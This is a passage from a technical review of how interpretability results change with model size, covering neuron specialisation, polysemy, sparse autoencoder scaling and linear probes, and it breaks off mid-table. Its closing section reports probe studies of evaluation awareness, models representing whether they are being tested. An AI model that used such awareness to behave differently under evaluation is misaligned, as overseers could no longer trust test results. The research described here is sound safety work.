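Gurnee and colleagues explain the first and third patterns with the quantization hypothesis, which holds that models learn features in order of how much each one reduces the loss. Small models learn the useful, common features, and larger models go on to learn features that reduce the loss less. Toy networks add features in a similar order as they widen, but the patterns here concern whether a feature has its own neuron, and a feature without one may still be represented.

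The fourth pattern may be noise. There was only one model of each size, so we can't tell an effect of size from random variation between training runs.

The average trend could also arise because larger models offer more neurons to search for the best match. The smallest model has 12,288 neurons and the largest has 524,288, about 43 times as many. Even if the typical neuron were no more specialised, the best of a larger pool would probably be a better match. Testing on held-out text guards against lucky fits to the training examples, but it doesn't remove this advantage. The random baseline doesn't remove it either, because it uses k random directions without picking the best of many.

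### Early layers and middle layers

A neuron's position in the network mattered as well as the model's size. For each of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues looked in early layers for neurons that respond to the term but not to either word in other contexts. They found many neurons that did this almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and the fragment "International Coven".

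A model can identify a phrase by combining neurons, even if none of them responds only to that phrase. In Pythia-1B, three neurons responded to "social security", but each also responded to a different set of other things. Adding up their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination observed.

Phrases suit this arrangement because only one of them can end at any given token, so two phrase features are never active together. They are also simply present or absent. Gurnee and colleagues show how much this helps with n such features in two dimensions. Space n arrows of length a evenly around a circle and use the same bias b for every reading. The readings are exactly 1 for the active feature and 0 for all others if

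a²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −a² cos(2π/n).

Five features can fit in a plane, but they need arrows of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45. A hundred can also fit, but they need arrows of length 22.5 and a bias of −506. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where features varied in strength and could occur together, a plane held about five.

Large weights combined with large negative biases might therefore be a sign of superposition. The researchers measured this combination for every neuron in all seven models and found it mostly in the first quarter of the layers. This is suggestive evidence of superposition at best, because the construction describes storage rather than computation by neurons. Something else might also produce the same weights.

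"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports middle-layer neurons that each seemed to represent a single feature, especially broad features of context. One neuron in Pythia-1B responded to the word "return" only when it appeared in Go code. Context is harder to store in superposition than phrases are, because a passage can be both in French and a legal document, and the evidence that it is French builds up gradually from many small clues.

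The researchers do not claim that these neurons respond to nothing else, because rare uses hardly show up in a random sample of text. For example, one neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but fewer than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings.

They also tested whether the models use the French neurons. Setting a single neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. The effect shrank by a factor of 40, about as much as the number of neurons grew, though with two models this match may be a coincidence. So even when a probe can read a feature from one neuron, the model's own computation may rely on many neurons for it, and this seems more common in larger models.

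### Dedicated neurons and a crowded stream

If features are more concentrated in larger models, this need not contradict the evidence that these models remain in superposition. As with mixtures of experts, less sharing among neurons doesn't mean less sharing in the residual stream. Two features can each have their own neuron and still have overlapping directions in the residual stream.

Giving more features their own neurons could make the stream more crowded. The next table compares the number of neurons with the width in five Pythia models.

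| Model | Layers | Width | Neurons in all layers | Neurons per dimension of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 | 12,288 | 24 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 98,304 | 96 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 131,072 | 64 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 327,680 | 128 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 524,288 | 128 |

In every model, each layer has four neurons per dimension of width. If every neuron in a single layer computed a different feature, the residual stream would have to hold four times as many features as it has dimensions, even with no superposition among the neurons. Across all layers, there are 24 neurons per dimension in the smallest model and 128 in the largest. Treating every neuron as a different feature is an extreme case, since some neurons surely duplicate one another and later layers can erase features that are no longer needed. Even so, superposition could disappear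 from the neurons and remain in the stream.

### One word with two meanings

Measurements of how many concepts share a neuron can be too high for a reason unrelated to superposition. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" is active whether the word means a lender or a riverside, so it can be miscounted as representing two unrelated concepts.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested this on 407 words with more than one meaning, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. It compared neuron activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. To illustrate the measure, suppose any two words have a baseline overlap c, a shared word adds w and a shared meaning adds s.

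| Pair of sentences | Example | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, same meaning | "bank" (lender) twice | c + w + s |
| Same word, different meaning | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) | c + w |
| Different word, same meaning | "bank" and "lender" | c + s |
| Different word, different meaning | "bank" and an unrelated word | c |

The ratio R_lex is the second overlap minus the third, divided by the first minus the fourth. If a shared word adds w to the overlap and a shared meaning adds s, this equals (w − s)/(w + s), which is above zero whenever w is greater than s.

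The ratio was above zero in every layer of every model. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which means that word form's share of the overlap above baseline fell from 87% to about 65%. The ratio also fell across the layers of larger models, from above 0.9 to below 0.3 in Pythia-12B and Llama-2-13B.

Model size made little difference overall. The average across GPT-2's layers is 0.48, compared with 0.45 for Llama-2-70B. The 70B figure is less certain, partly because it comes from a compressed version of the model. The additive description is also only approximate. The reported departure from it is below 0.04 in all models, but a departure near that limit would be large for Llama-2-70B, where w + s is only about 0.09.

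Standard metrics can count a neuron as polysemantic when it only detects a word that has several meanings. Among the neurons these metrics flagged, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form. That figure covers only inputs containing words with several meanings, so it doesn't mean that 57% of measured polysemanticity is spurious. Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the metric in GPT-2, which reclassified 10.4% of flagged neurons on average across layers. They consider this a conservative lower bound because they corrected for only the 50 clearest word detectors per word. The correction also needs text with human labels for each word's meaning, so nobody can yet apply it routinely.

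If word form adds a similar share of overlap at every model size, comparisons between sizes are still valid even though each measurement is too high. The similar averages for GPT-2 and Llama-2-70B suggest that it does.

The sparse probing results are less vulnerable to this problem. The tests for compound terms deliberately included each word in other phrases, and the Go neuron responded differently to different uses of the same word. Word form also cannot explain why one neuron responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", which share no words.

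Ait Hou and Hwa also removed small groups of neurons that distinguish between a word's meanings. This changed the output three to five times as much as removing the same number of other neurons in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion. As with the French neurons, the larger models depended less on the few neurons that looked most specialised.

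### Starting from the neuron

A search for the best French neuron doesn't show what the other half a million neurons in the model do. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead tried to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They showed GPT-4 passages of text together with a neuron's activations and had it write a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text. They scored the explanation mainly by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

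Most explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI, where the team worked, said most of these were not very interesting. The method worked even less well on larger models. In their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the scores as plummeting as the explained model grows.

This is compatible with the apparently opposite trend in the Pythia models, because a larger model can have a better neuron for French while its typical neuron becomes harder to describe. Splitting might cause both, since a neuron for one narrow use of capital letters is more specialised than a neuron for capitals in general, and harder to sum up from a few examples. OpenAI suggested that scores might also fall because later layers are harder to explain and larger models usually have more of them. A falling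 score could reflect more sharing of neurons between features, finer features or the limits of GPT-4 as an explainer.

The scores are also a weak measure of what neurons do. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons and found high error rates even among the most confident explanations. The neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts the explanations named.

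In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested, among other things, whether larger models have room to give features their own units. They picked about 84 units at random from each of nine models, which had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Human participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more.

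Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, where guessing would give 50%. They did slightly worse on the newest models than on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the nine. Models trained on 400 million images were no easier to interpret on average than those trained on about one million, though in the models trained on more images, the later layers were easier to interpret than the early ones.

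Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the new images were the most extreme examples in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply. The nine models also differ in design, and the largest has only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with about 100 times in the Pythia study. The design differences could hide a small effect of size, but a large one should have been visible.

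## Do sparse autoencoders set up on small models carry over to larger ones?

Researchers can train sparse autoencoders on large language models with much the same method as on small ones, but they have to change most of the settings. An autoencoder trained on a small model won't work on a wider one, because its directions have only as many coordinates as the small model has dimensions.

Sparse autoencoders are appealing because single neurons are hard to describe. Most of the directions an autoencoder finds do not closely match any single neuron. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, compared a random sample of the directions they had found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the directions, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

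### The training objective

Researchers call an autoencoder's hidden units latents, which keeps them distinct from the features that the model itself represents. The full set of latents is a dictionary. For an activation vector x, latent i has an activity fᵢ and a direction dᵢ:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the vectors eᵢ, dᵢ and b and the numbers cᵢ to reduce the loss

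|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with total activity and is scaled by λ. Without the factor |dᵢ|, training could shrink the penalty almost to zero by making the activities tiny and the directions long.

The L1 penalty also makes latent activations too low. Suppose the input x contains a single feature of strength a, and one latent has exactly its direction, with length 1. If that latent's activation is f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. The activation is therefore too low by λ/2, or zero if the feature's strength is below λ/2.

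This makes λ hard to reuse across models. Templeton and colleagues rescaled activations so that their average squared length equals the model's width, and set λ to 5. The resulting cut-off of 2.5 is 11% of a typical activation vector's length at a width of 512 but only 4% at a width of 4,096, so the same λ is a weaker constraint in the wider model.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK fixes the number of active latents directly, which makes models easier to compare.

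### Dropping, merging and splitting

In the single-feature example, a latent for the feature lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)² each time the feature occurs. If the feature occurs with probability p, the average reduction is p(a − λ/2)². A dictionary with too few latents should therefore drop rare and weak features first, much as a toy network below its critical width tends to drop the rarest ones.

A small dictionary can also merge features. Suppose two features of strength 1 are each active with probability p, are never active together, and have directions with a dot product of 0.6. If one latent has to represent both, pointing it halfway between them leaves an expected squared error of 0.4p, while pointing it at one feature and letting it activate weakly on the other leaves 0.64p. If the directions were perpendicular, merging would not reduce the error. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues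 trained on word correlations, related words had overlapping directions, so a small dictionary is most likely to merge related features.

When a sparse autoencoder has latents to spare, one latent can split into several narrower ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders of increasing size on a one-layer language model. In their best-known example, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three narrower latents in a larger autoencoder.

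The sparsity penalty encourages a sparse autoencoder to learn latents for combinations of features. Suppose a text is in base64 and consists mostly of digits, and the model represents these properties as two perpendicular features of strength 1. Using a separate latent for each feature gives a total activity of 2, while a single latent for "base64 with digits" reconstructs the same vector with an activity of 1.41. The dictionary may therefore have three latents where the model has two features, and the general base64 latent may not activate on base64 that contains digits.

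*Med-SegLens* (2026) shows both problems in models that outline structures in medical images. Dictionaries with an expansion factor of 8 had broad, partly merged latents. At 32, latents split and many more were dead (never active). The best compromise for this kind of model was 16, but nothing suggests that 16 is right elsewhere.

Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could fill the space densely with directions and reconstruct everything with one active latent per token, but would reveal nothing about the model. Reconstruction error alone therefore can't determine the right dictionary size.

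### How many features are there to find?

The critical-width formula is no help here because, for a large model, it permits vastly more features than any dictionary could hold. Adler and Shavit's limit on how many features a network can compute, which grows roughly as the square of the number of neurons, is more useful. The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly argues that the number of things a model can learn seems to grow with the square of the residual stream's width.

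If that is right, a fixed number of latents per dimension covers less and less of a model as the model widens. The table leaves out constant factors, so only the trend in the last column matters.

| Width | Dictionary with 8 latents per dimension | Width squared | Dictionary as a share of width squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4,096 | 262,144 | 1.6% |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 4.2 million | 0.4% |
| 8,192 | 65,536 | 67 million | 0.1% |

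### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096. They judged subjectively that more training data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret. It was not yet known whether the method would work on a production model.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The autoencoders differed greatly in how many of their latents went unused.

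| Latents in dictionary | Share dead | Latents still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Making the dictionary 32 times larger yielded only about 11 times as many working latents. The LessWrong post estimates that the largest dictionary had about 2,800 latents per dimension, assuming Sonnet is as wide as GPT-3. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's size.

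Even this dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues could find latents for only about 60% of them. They also found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, as expected from the calculation of savings above.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* mainly tested specificity, the probability that a concept is present when its latent is active. Claude 3 Opus scored about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, and strong activations matched the expected concept well. The researchers found it harder to measure how reliably a latent becomes active when its concept is present. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the further question of how likely the dictionary is to contain a latent for a given important feature. Specificity can't answer this, because a dictionary could score perfectly on it and still lack most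 of the features that matter to a safety researcher.

### Dead latents are partly a training problem

The results of Gao and colleagues suggest that latents can die even when a dictionary still has features to find. Without precautions, up to 90% of their latents died. They then started training with each latent's encoder vector equal to its decoder vector, and added a second loss that trains dead latents to model the remaining error. With both changes, only 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

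These researchers and Templeton and colleagues count a latent as dead if it isn't active on any of 10 million tokens. A latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually fail this test even if it worked perfectly, so some latents counted as dead may represent rare but genuine features. This should matter more for larger models if they represent rarer features.

### One recipe on several sizes of model

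Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on a series of models of increasing size, including GPT-4, that shared an architecture and training set-up. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Because the architecture and training set-up stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence that dictionary sizes chosen on small models are too small for large ones.

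For GPT-4, they fitted a formula for the error of a dictionary with n latents, of which k are active:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

An error of 1 means that the autoencoder does no better than always predicting the average activation vector. The second part doesn't depend on n, so it is a floor that no increase in dictionary size removes. The formula gives these values:

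| Number of latents | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At k = 32, making the dictionary 128 times larger reduces the error by less than a third. The part of the error above the floor falls as n to the power −0.16, where n is the dictionary size. A dictionary that covers only the most common features would show this scaling if feature frequencies followed a power law with an exponent α of about 1.16, by the same argument that gives the loss of a toy network in weak superposition. This estimate is rough, because the error exponent changes with k, an autoencoder setting that can't affect the true feature frequencies.

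By this reading, improvement is slower in larger models because they have a longer tail of rare features. Alternatively, a larger model may have more features active on each token, so 32 latents would describe a smaller part of each activation vector. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because k was the same for every model.

Replacing GPT-4's activations with autoencoder reconstructions damaged its predictions more than the usual measure suggests. Gao and colleagues found that, with reconstructions from the 16-million-latent dictionary, the model kept 98.2% of its performance relative to a baseline in which the activations were set to zero. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The model's loss with the reconstructions matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

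### Errors that more latents do not remove

Some of the floor may come from features that aren't directions. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 ready-made autoencoders for the 2B and 9B sizes of Gemma 2. They fitted a separate scaling law to each layer and found that the benefit of a larger dictionary varied greatly with depth. In both models it was low in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through. The peak exponent was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's at the same relative depth.

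The set of activation vectors in a layer can be curved, and a few straight directions approximate a curved surface poorly. The error grows with the curvature. In the 9B model, one estimated measure of this curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the scaling exponent between layers. It also predicted the exponent in layers left out of the fit better than depth did.

In the Gemma models, curvature is correlated with other properties, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial datasets to vary curvature separately from the number of dimensions the data locally occupy. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mainly determined the error that remained at the largest dictionary size. Autoencoders reconstructed exactly flat data almost perfectly.

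The evidence from real models is weaker, because only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate a floor, and the larger dictionaries had received different amounts of training from the smaller ones. Still, results from the middle layers of a small model may be a poor guide to a late layer of a large one, even within the same model family.

### Comparisons that mix several changes

Reconstruction error can appear to fall with model size when ready-made autoencoders differ in how many latents they use. In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025), error fell from Pythia 70M to GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B, but the share of latents active at a time rose more than a hundredfold, from about 0.00026% to 0.03%. An autoencoder that uses more latents reconstructs better, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

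*ScopeSAE* (2026) controls for some of this by making k proportional to the model's width. It applies one recipe to Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the number of interpretable latents rose from 433 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 14,022 in Llama-3.1-8B. That is about 32 times as many for 16 times the parameters, but the two models are from different families, so part of the increase may come from how they were built and trained. More than 97% of the 8B model's dictionary of 32,768 latents still had distinct directions. That alone doesn't show that the dictionary is large enough, because a dictionary too small to represent all the model's features could be just as well used.

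Oddly, the recipe also led models to predict text slightly better with the reconstructions than with their own activations. The autoencoders therefore aren't copying the activations exactly, and some of their latents may not describe what the original model does.

Some training improvements carry over to larger models. *Aligned Training* (2026) tested a change to training that adds no new settings. The change improved reconstruction on both Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, at three dictionary sizes and every sparsity level tested.

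Reproducing an autoencoder's latents in a second training run is harder than getting a good reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers three language models and four autoencoder designs, the share of latents that recurred between separately trained autoencoders kept growing substantially with more data, while measures of how well the autoencoders functioned followed a different pattern. Enough training data to stabilize reconstruction error on a small model may therefore be too little to stabilize the latents, especially on a larger model with a larger dictionary.

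### Do latents beat a simple probe?

If a dictionary recovers a model's features, its latents should detect those features well. Gao and colleagues tested this on 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, using the best single latent for each task. Scores generally improved with dictionary size, and latents beat individual coordinates of the residual stream. Those coordinates are a weak baseline because they have little meaning individually, and a linear probe trained on the whole activation vector would be a much stronger one.

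*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues in which sparse autoencoder latents did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines on probing tasks. This is not very surprising, because the autoencoder is trained without labels and its latents leave out whatever it fails to reconstruct, which in GPT-4 is a sizeable share of the activations.

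The result is evidence against using autoencoders when you already know what to look for and have labels. It matters less for finding features nobody has thought to label. Saurez and colleagues offer some support for that use. They found that latents trained without labels lined up with the directions of words that name a class, such as "France" for texts about France. This suggests that probes and autoencoders pick up the same structure, even if probes read it more accurately.

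### Circuits built from latents

Researchers also treat latents as parts of a circuit and trace which ones contribute to an output. In Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a latent that was active on code functions that perform addition, including functions that only call another function that adds. It was among the ten latents that contributed most when the model computed the result of such code. When they forced it to be active on a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3.

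Comparing circuits between a small and a large model is risky because differences between their dictionaries can look like differences between the models. If the larger model's dictionary splits a base64 latent into three, one step in the small model's circuit becomes three parallel steps in the large model's, even if both models compute the same thing. If the larger model's dictionary has no latent for some intermediate idea, its circuit will have a gap that looks like a difference in reasoning. A fair comparison first requires evidence that both dictionaries cover the relevant features about equally well.

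### What to refit

When moving from a small model to a larger one, it is reasonable to keep the type of objective, the precautions against dead latents and perhaps the relative depth of the layer, but the numerical settings need refitting. The table gives starting points for a model eight times as wide, based on the relationships above, though nobody has tested them together.

| Setting | Suggested change | Reason |
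|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 64 times larger | Features may grow as width squared |
| Training tokens | About 15 times more | In GPT-4, tokens needed grew as dictionary size to the power 0.65 |
| Learning rate | 8 times lower | The highest workable rate fell as one over the square root of dictionary size |
| Active latents per token (k) | 8 times more | Keeps k proportional to width, as in *ScopeSAE* |
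| Penalty λ, if used instead of k | 2.8 times higher | Keeps the cut-off at the same share of the activation vector's length |

The last two rows assume that the larger model's features keep their share of the activation vector, which nobody can check in advance. Gao and colleagues found that several quality measures got worse when k approached the model's width, so k also has an upper limit.

The London boroughs are a good template for testing whether a dictionary still covers a model. Researchers can list concepts that the model demonstrably knows, order them by how often they occur in text, and find the frequency below which the dictionary lacks latents for them. If that frequency is higher for the larger model than for the smaller one, the dictionary covers the larger model less well. They can also train a dictionary several times larger and look for new latents that match known concepts,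 rather than finer versions of old ones. If the model's loss rises sharply when reconstructions replace its activations, the dictionary is missing something the model uses, though this test does not identify what.

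## Which concepts can be read linearly only above a certain model size?

Nobody has yet shown that a concept becomes linearly readable at a definite model size. In several studies, linear probes worked poorly in the smallest models and well in larger ones. But most of these studies tested few sizes, and some of the apparent jumps depend on how the researchers scored the probes. The most convincing case is pairings of words within a prompt, which probes could read in Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters but not in those with 410 million or fewer.

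### Pairings within a prompt

When a prompt gives a different task to each of several people or objects, a model has to keep track of which task belongs to which one, which researchers call binding. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models prompts that listed six pairings, followed by distracting text and a question about one of them. The pairings changed at random on every trial. A linear probe on the residual stream at the last token had to identify the correct task out of 25.

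A random guess is right 4% of the time, but a probe that detected only which six tasks the prompt mentioned would be right 17% of the time, so the baseline is 17%. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the probe's accuracy stayed near this baseline throughout training. In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, it rose during training and ended between 65% and 71%.

This is better evidence for a threshold than most studies offer. The models share a design and training text, and a second implementation with separate analysis code also showed a clear improvement during training at 1.4 billion parameters but not at 410 million. Extra depth can't explain the difference, because the 1B model is twice as wide as the 410M model but has fewer layers. Pythia has no size between 410M and 1B, so the change could be abrupt or spread over that range.

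The scores depend heavily on the procedure. In the 1.4B model, accuracy was about 38% at the final layer and 70% at the best layer, while the second implementation reached 97%. Scores in a second model family, OLMo-2, did not rise with size, but its smallest model has 1 billion parameters, and the release does not include the code for those results.

### Grammar and truth

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 models from five families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe was the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They computed it from 1,600 sentences of many kinds, then tested it on 67 other datasets, each covering one narrow type of error, such as "these dogs likes to jump". A probe succeeded on a dataset if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a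 significant margin of at least 5 percentage points.

Probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets in Pythia-14M and on 63 in Qwen3-14B. They succeeded on at least 27 in every model except the smallest. The success rate rose with model size, though with a lot of scatter. In a second experiment, where each probe was trained on a single dataset, size accounted for 59% of the variation between models when the probe read the last token. With so many sizes tested, a sharp threshold for grammaticality in general should have been visible.

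The success rate exaggerates the improvement. A probe that beat the shuffled-label probes by 4 points on every dataset would have a success rate of zero, while one that beat them by 6 points could have a rate of 100%. Even in five of the models with the strongest signals, successful probes averaged only about 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

These probes also had to generalize to types of error they were not built from. They generally did better on the type they were built from, and this advantage was largest in small and medium-sized models. Small models may therefore represent several narrow kinds of ungrammaticality along different directions, while larger models come closer to having a single direction for all of them.

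*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that probes for true and false statements carried over to new kinds of statement better in larger models. The paper attributes this to larger models representing more general concepts, since knowing more facts wouldn't necessarily produce the same improvement. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) found weaker separation of truth-related directions in the smaller of its models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and tentatively suggested that a representation of truth emerges with scale. Neither paper identifies a size at which truth becomes readable.

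### Whether a model can recall a fact

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether a probe can predict, before a model answers, if the model can recall a fact. Their prompts were incomplete statements about films, songs, cities and football players, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". They labelled a fact as known if more of the answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true.

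The table gives the results for four Pythia models. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen known fact higher than a randomly chosen forgotten one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Parameters | Baseline accuracy | Probe accuracy | Gain over baseline | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0 points | 0.55 |
| 1.4 billion | 80.3% | 83.1% | 2.8 points | 0.84 |
| 6.9 billion | 74.6% | 82.7% | 8.1 points | 0.86 |
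| 12 billion | 67.4% | 79.4% | 12.0 points | 0.85 |

The gain over the baseline rises steadily with model size, while AUROC jumps between the first two models and then stays flat. Whether the same probes appear to show a gradual trend or a threshold therefore depends on the measure.

Part of the steady rise comes from the baseline, which seems to be the accuracy of always answering "forgotten". Larger models recall more facts, so this baseline falls and the probe has more room to improve. As a share of the largest possible gain, the four models' gains are 0%, 14%, 32% and 37%, which still rise but flatten towards the end. AUROC is the better measure for comparing sizes because it doesn't depend on how many facts a model recalls.

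Tamoyan and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum size before the self-knowledge signal appears, but that the signal's strength is not proportional to size. The minimum is somewhere between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, a twentyfold range, because they tested none of the three Pythia models between those sizes. This minimum may also reveal little about self-knowledge, since a very small model can recall few facts. Model family mattered more than size. A probe on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.90, higher than for any Pythia model they tested.

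### Why a smooth trend can look like a threshold

Accuracy and AUROC are bounded, so they compress differences near chance and near a perfect score. Suppose a probe's readings with and without a concept form two bell curves of equal width, and the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, doubles at each step up in model size. In the toy model, the distance would double if each step quadrupled the width while the number of active features stayed the same, because crosstalk shrinks as one over the square root of the width.

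| Distance between the curves | Accuracy | AUROC | At least 5 points above chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 0.56 | No |
| 0.4 | 58% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 66% | 0.71 | Yes |
| 1.6 | 79% | 0.87 | Yes |
| 3.2 | 95% | 0.99 | Yes |
| 6.4 | 99.9% | 1.00 | Yes |

The underlying trend is the same at every step, but accuracy hardly changes at first, then rises quickly and levels off. Testing only the second, fourth and sixth sizes would give 58%, 79% and 100%, which would make it look as if the concept suddenly became readable. A pass mark of 5 points adds a jump between the first two rows. Once accuracy reaches its ceiling, it can't show further improvement.

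One remedy is to measure how far a probe falls short of a perfect score. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, did this for 60 models, using probes that predicted how hard people had found 500 competition maths problems. The score, which was the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, rose from 0.82 to 0.89 as models grew. In their fit, the gap to a perfect correlation is proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.045, so a model ten times larger has a gap only 10% smaller. Size explained 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap. Difficulty therefore seems to be readable across the whole range of sizes, and slightly more accurately in larger models.

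The trend was weaker when the difficulty ratings were based on how often language models, rather than people, had solved the problems. The best correlation was then 0.58, and model size explained only 12% of the variation.

### Evaluation awareness and a claimed phase transition

The boldest claim of a size threshold concerns evaluation awareness, a model's representation of whether someone is testing it. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, studied this and five other states, such as how risky a task seems. For each state, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that asked the same question after different openings. For evaluation awareness, one opening said that the answer would be scored, and the other said that a friend was asking casually. They tested whether a probe at the last token of the prompt could tell the two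 versions apart.

Averaged over the six states, the probes' accuracy at the best layer was 63% in Qwen3-0.6B, 85% in Qwen3-14B and about 100% in the Qwen3 models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Li and colleagues call this increase a phase transition and place it at roughly 10 billion parameters.

They tested no model between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, although Li and Kim used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion. The data therefore can't show where a transition occurs or whether it is abrupt. A power law fitted to the distance between the curves for the two smaller models would give about 91% accuracy at 30 billion parameters. The observed accuracy was 100%, so a smooth trend doesn't fully explain the result. But the two larger models are mixtures of experts, while the smaller ones are dense. The 30B model uses only about 3 billion parameters on each token, fewer than the 14B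 model.

Some of the numbers also need checking. Every accuracy reported for the 235B model, and for a Llama 4 model that averaged 74%, is a multiple of one-seventh. This suggests the test sets had only seven examples, although the paper describes 400 labelled examples per state. For the 0.6B model, the accuracies for evaluation awareness and for the audience's expertise are identical at all ten layers shown, probably because of a copying error.

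The transition also looks different when the same probes are tested on questions from a benchmark they had not seen. Li and colleagues found that average accuracy on these questions peaked at 94% in the 14B model and was lower in the larger ones. They attribute most of this decline to states whose best probes were in the first layers, where a probe may be detecting the wording of the opening.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measured evaluation awareness with different prompts and found a different trend. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, they reported that it follows a smooth power law in model size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They built their probes from 203 examples and tested them on 400 prompts labelled as evaluation or deployment. Their score was the absolute difference between the AUROC and 0.5. They left the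 Qwen models, whose results were anomalous, out of the power-law analysis and pointed to earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) included the Qwen models again, using a similar probe and the same test prompts, and found no sign that the models had memorised the prompts. The table gives the results for six sizes of Qwen2.5.

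| Parameters | Best AUROC | Position of the best layer (0% = start, 100% = end) |
|---|---|---|
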